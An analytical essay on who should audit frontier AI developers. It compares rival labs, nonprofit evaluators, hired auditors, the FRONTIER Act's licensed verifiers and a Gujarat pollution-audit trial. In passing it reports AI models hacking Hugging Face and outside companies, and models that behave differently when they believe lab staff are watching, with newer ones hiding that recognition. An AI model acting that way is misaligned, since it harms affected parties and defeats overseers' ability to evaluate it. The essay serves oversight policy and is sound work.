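All of the obvious candidates to judge AI developers have interests of their own. The US government wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so it has a reason to dislike findings that would hold American companies back. It also seems reluctant to do the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official saying that if companies were so worried, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

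Rival developers know the technology, but they gain when a competitor's model fails. In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems on a small scale, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits.

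Rival labs might also judge each other too leniently. Vermeule describes local tennis tournaments that cannot afford referees for the early rounds, so each player calls the balls that land on her own side. The players have some reason to be fair, because an opponent can retaliate for a bad call, but Vermeule thinks the calls get more self-serving as the match goes on. Labs reviewing each other could also retaliate, but they might instead settle on mutual leniency, and the people at risk from their models would have no part in the reviews.

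Nonprofit evaluators have no model to sell, but critics object to them for other reasons. METR investigated how OpenAI's models came to hack Hugging Face. Curi reports that some people at METR have been criticized for close ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members think AI could cause a global catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and it has said it takes no money from frontier labs. People in the industry add that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

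The criticism about beliefs deserves an answer, because Lord Hoffmann had no money at stake in Pinochet's case either. But the two complaints about METR imply opposite biases. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe is more likely to exaggerate a model's dangers, while one with friends or family at a lab is more likely to play them down. The size of the interest also matters, and no evaluator has nearly as much to gain or lose from the verdict on a leading model as its developer does.

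Vermeule himself says that one has to compare the biases of all the available institutions, so it is not enough to show that everyone has an interest. One can also set interests against each other, as Madison hoped to do with the branches of government. If an evaluator known for its worries about AI clears a model, the finding is more convincing than the developer's own because it goes against the evaluator's bias. People believe a company's damaging admissions for a similar reason. Vermeule is sceptical of Madison's scheme, because nothing guarantees that competition between biased institutions will produce fair results. That is a good reason to make evaluators publish their evidence, so that people with other biases can examine it.

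### What outsiders can find out

An evaluator could be impartial and still know too little. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called the proposal naive in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In his experience, auditors who receive a million documents are no better off than auditors who receive none, because they mostly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and such experts are hard to find.

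Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would also keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from the published findings. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be commercial and political.

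Timing also limits what evaluators can find. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo has been preparing to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, so it would benefit from the change it recommends, but its point about timing seems right.

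The methods may be a harder problem than access. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out important questions, such as how often a model writes code with security holes. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them, even when the tasks are the same. The effects were small on average, but with supposed AI lab employees the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

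Weak evaluation methods are a poor argument for self-assessment because the developer has the same problem. If nobody knows how to measure whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic's staff don't know either. The Transluce result may slightly favour outsiders, since the models changed their behaviour for lab employees.

Agreed standards would help, but in September Krywko reported that none yet existed for a rigorous audit. That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit and whether it should require evaluators inside the leading companies.

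### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues defined frontier AI auditing as an outside body rigorously checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would do both using deep, secure access to information that the public cannot see. The researchers wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users.

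Many of the authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. But the authors also include Dean Ball, who argues that technologists should take the lead in setting safety rules. The listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

Under one proposal, auditors would examine whole companies as well as individual models. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is safe while a riskier model is running inside the company. Or the company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. In either case, an accurate audit of the product would give a misleading picture of the company.

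Since no single audit can rule out everything, the authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access and time | What it could detect | What it could miss | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled probing; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
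| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internal workings; test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine any process | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
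| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, several separate teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At the first level, auditors still accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. The authors counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth infeasible without more research. They had in mind uses such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

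At the second level, an auditor could help resolve disputes over self-assessment by repeating a sample of Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5.2, or by checking whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic had not said what score would change its mind is harder to address. An auditor can confirm a score by repeating the test, but cannot say whether the model passed if nobody has set a pass mark. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria.

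The paper predicted that the second level would become feasible by mid-2026 only if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. There was no agreed standard for a rigorous audit by September, so that timetable looks optimistic.

### Money, delay and responsibility

Money is a small part of the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more, while the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are tiny for companies valued at over a trillion dollars, but smaller developers would notice them more. A company that pays for audits when its competitors do not may also lose ground, which is a reason to audit all developers.

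Delay is a more serious drawback. Anthropic made separate findings about Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026. If each had needed a fresh audit lasting several months, the auditors would either have held up the releases or reported on models that Anthropic had already replaced. Delay also harms people if the model would have helped with, for example, medical research or fixing security holes. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different speeds. Auditors could examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review big decisions when they arise, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

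Hamilton's argument about pardons also applies to some of these decisions. If a company discovers that a released model is helping people build weapons, it should be able to shut the model down without waiting for an auditor. The maxim gives little reason to object, because the company is then acting against its commercial interest. A sensible rule might let the developer tighten its safeguards alone but require an outside opinion before it loosens them. Like Madison's two-thirds vote, this would make the self-serving decision harder but leave it with the developer, which knows the most.

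Some people also fear that outside judgment would weaken a developer's own sense of responsibility. Safety staff might take less care if they expected someone else to catch their mistakes, and executives might treat a successful audit as the end of their duty. There is little direct evidence about this in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues instead expect that a company may invest in better safeguards earlier if it knows an outsider will examine them. But they also warn that audits can turn into box-ticking, and that the public tends to believe a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. People could easily misread a first-level AI audit in the same way. The risk is probably lower if the developer still has to argue that its model is safe and the auditor's job is to look for faults in the argument.

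### Replacing the developer's judgment or checking it

An outside body could replace the developer's judgment with its own, so that the company could not release a model until the body decided the model was safe enough. Or the body could check the developer's judgment by examining the evidence, repeating some of the tests and publishing its own conclusion. A stronger check would let the body overrule the developer. In the case about the American drug-enforcement agent, the Attorney General could still certify that the agent had been doing his job, but the courts could overrule her.

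The objections to replacing the developer with an outside judge are strong enough to rule it out for now, though that could change. The developer's staff know more about the model than anyone else, leaving every release decision entirely to outsiders would be slow, and those outsiders would have the final say despite having interests of their own. Drug regulators decide whether companies may sell new medicines, but they can rely on established methods for clinical trials, and AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

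The same objections are much weaker against checking. A checker can notice that a developer left out its worst results without knowing as much as the developer does, and it can be useful without being free of all interests, provided its interests differ from the developer's. The developer keeps its expertise and responsibility, and the second-level audits that would make such a check worthwhile cost little compared with the models.

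The objections do show that a check can be too weak to be worth much. A first-level audit cannot detect concealment, yet a developer could advertise it as proof of safety. An audit's outcome depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. They also want protected channels for employees to report what the company has left out, and rewards for employees who do.

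## Whether an auditor chosen and paid by the developer is independent

A developer that accepts an outside audit usually chooses the auditor. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies for ruining their business. Massey was going to appeal to the state's highest court, whose five judges are elected, and one seat was up in 2004. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin unseat the sitting judge. Only $1,000 went to Benjamin's campaign, the most state law allowed, and most of the rest went to a group that attacked his opponent. Blankenship spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused to step aside from the case, and in 2007 joined a 3–2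 majority that threw out the award.

Nobody showed that Blankenship had asked Benjamin for anything, and Benjamin had voted against Massey in other cases. Esenberg writes in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down* that before this case, the Court had required judges to withdraw only if they had a financial interest in the outcome or were in some sense acting as both judge and prosecutor. In this case, the Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn because he might feel a "debt of gratitude". Justice Kennedy linked this to the maxim, writing that similar fears of bias can arise when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" without the consent of the other parties. The state court then heard the appeal again without Benjamin, and Massey still won.

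A developer that hires its auditor has more control than Blankenship had over Benjamin. Blankenship could only try to persuade voters, and he could not remove Benjamin once Benjamin had won a twelve-year term. A developer appoints its auditor directly and can appoint a different one next year. The auditor therefore has future income to consider as well as past favours, which puts it closer to the mayor in Tumey, who earned his $12 only if he convicted. Kennedy's point about consent also applies, because the people at risk from a model have no say in who audits it, whereas two companies in arbitration both agree to the arbitrator.

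Still, an auditor's opinion isn't binding, whereas Benjamin's vote helped to decide a $50 million case. Esenberg notes that the Court repeatedly called the facts of Caperton "rare", "extraordinary" and "extreme". Companies, by contrast, routinely hire their own auditors. An audit firm with many clients might also care more about its reputation than about any one fee. Experiments are needed to determine whether letting companies choose and pay their auditors distorts audits.

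### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which in 1996 began requiring environmental audits of many polluting plants. Each plant chose a private auditor, agreed a fee and paid it. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state pollution board, which could order the plant to close. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year randomized trial of a different system.

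The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that came close to the re-checks.

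The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from factory chimneys), when the true figure was 59%. They tended to report readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad firms with good ones.

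The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The pollution board adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. But the researchers tested their changes together, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from separating auditors from their clients and how much from re-checking the auditors' work.

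### What carries over to AI

Like a Gujarati factory, an AI developer wants a finding that it is below a threshold, and an auditor who reports otherwise risks losing the work. Gujarat's re-checks would be harder to copy. Engineers there could return to a chimney, take a second reading and compare it with the first. A second AI auditor could confirm a benchmark score but not a broad judgment about danger, so it would also be hard to pay auditors according to their accuracy.

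Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and not many more qualified evaluators. Several of those evaluators have friends or former colleagues at the companies, so a random draw would sometimes pick someone with ties to the developer. The factories presumably cut their emissions because the regulator could act against them after an honest report. An honest report about an AI model would do less to change the developer's behavior if no regulator could act on it.

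AI auditing looks better in some ways. Evaluators such as METR are well known, and thousands of outsiders test a model once it is public, so fraud as crude as Gujarat's would probably be discovered. But a generous reading of ambiguous results might go unnoticed, and most disputed findings about frontier models involve ambiguous results.

Developers can also influence an evaluator without paying it. METR takes no money from frontier labs, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developer can invite a different evaluator next time. Assigning evaluators at random would solve this problem if developers had to give access to whoever was assigned, but paying evaluators from a central pool would not.

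### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in reports of the December follow-up. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

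1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives the auditors' reports.

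The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's task force agreed on some in early December. Each company has until 31 December to hire an external auditor and form its internal safety team. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish an audit, so a company can meet the deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

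The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits, and strict qualifications would probably suit established firms like hers. But the gap matters because, for example, an auditor might review controls it helped to design. The timetable makes this more likely, because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due and may well ask them to help write the standards.

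A board committee could be a useful protection if it appointed the auditor itself, as audit committees do at American listed companies, because the executives responsible for a release would then not choose who reviews it. But directors still answer to shareholders, who have much the same interest in the release as the executives.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would legally require outside checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees. Even the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

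The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. These rules would deal with interests like Lord Cottenham's shares and the Ohio mayor's fee, but the auditor would still have an interest in being hired again.

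Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is a broader question than compliance. It would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate.

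The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not bury a bad one. The public would get a redacted copy, and officials could ask for a review of redactions they thought excessive. An IVO could not block a release itself, but it would recommend changes and give an opinion on the developer's response. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

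Most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs do not exist yet. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write them, including rules on disclosing funding and checking staff, to ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That will be difficult when IVOs' fees come from the industry's largest companies. Each developer would choose its own IVO, and the bill's section on IVOs would not stop it from switching to a more lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls the incentive this creates a "key design flaw".

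Fathom, which supports the bill, expects competition to improve IVOs' methods, and argues that the government's power to revoke their licences would make them accountable for real-world results. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved insufficiently safe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. But this threat deters bad audits only if they are likely to be discovered. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might attract clients for years before anything went wrong. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to become IVOs, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

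A less prominent clause, which would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, may be more useful. This is much like the re-checks in Gujarat. If officials did this often, without warning and with a different IVO, a lenient verifier would run a much greater risk of being caught. Re-checking also requires good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

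Some states have acted before Congress. Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A Connecticut pilot allows the state to approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. But the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passes the bill as written before 2028, the Illinois audits may never start.

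### Taking the choice away from the developer

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a system much like the one in Gujarat. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them between companies after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie cite the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

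The plan's weak point is that companies would join voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would bring the members together and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked its assessors could stop paying them or deny them access, whereas a factory in Gujarat was legally required to accept an audit. Congress could make payment and access compulsory, but the plan would then need the same political support as the FRONTIER Act.

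AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the developer's risks would have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to be accurate that a hired auditor lacks. This should work reasonably well for accidents like the break-ins at outside companies, which may be frequent enough for insurers to learn from. It would work worse for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit and it has no past claims to help it set a price. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurance, but warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the risks of driving.

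The industry seems to prefer a shared standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body would have plenty of expertise and would not depend on any single company.

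An auditing body that developers fund jointly might still depend on them as a group. The College of Physicians was also a body of experts policing its own trade, and its members gained from keeping competitors out. Leading developers could write tests that suited their own models and burdened smaller rivals, or be lenient with one another. FINRA has some protection against this because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to fix the faults they find.

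The other main option is a government institute. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is funded by the public rather than developers and designs its own tests. But it needs developers' cooperation to get access to models before release, and it has no power to block a release.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the judge | Who pays | Who sets the test | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
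|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the public sees what it publishes | Developer |
| Hired auditor (White House accord) | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor, by agreement | Committee of the developer's board | Developer and its board |
| Licensed IVO (FRONTIER Act) | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | IVO, with government approval | Government and developer; the public gets a redacted copy | Developer; Commerce Secretary if catastrophe is imminent |
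| Assigned auditor (Gujarat trial) | Random draw | Central pool | Government, through legal limits | Pollution board | Pollution board |
| Pool-funded auditor (Koivula and Tlaie) | Fund | Developers jointly | Fund approves the methods | Not settled | Developer, unless a law empowers someone else |
| Government institute (Britain) | Government | Taxpayers | Institute | Government and developer; the public sees what they publish | Developer; government if it has legal powers |

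Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act much closer to the Gujarat system with one amendment requiring the Under Secretary to assign a licensed IVO to each developer for a fixed fee. The developer would still pay, but this would matter far less if it could not choose the IVO, bargain over the fee or dismiss the IVO for an unwelcome finding. Since there may be few IVOs at first, a random draw could pick one that lacks the right experts or has a former employee of the developer on its team. The Under Secretary could rule out unsuitable firms and draw from the rest, and even if only one firm remained, the developer would not have chosen it.
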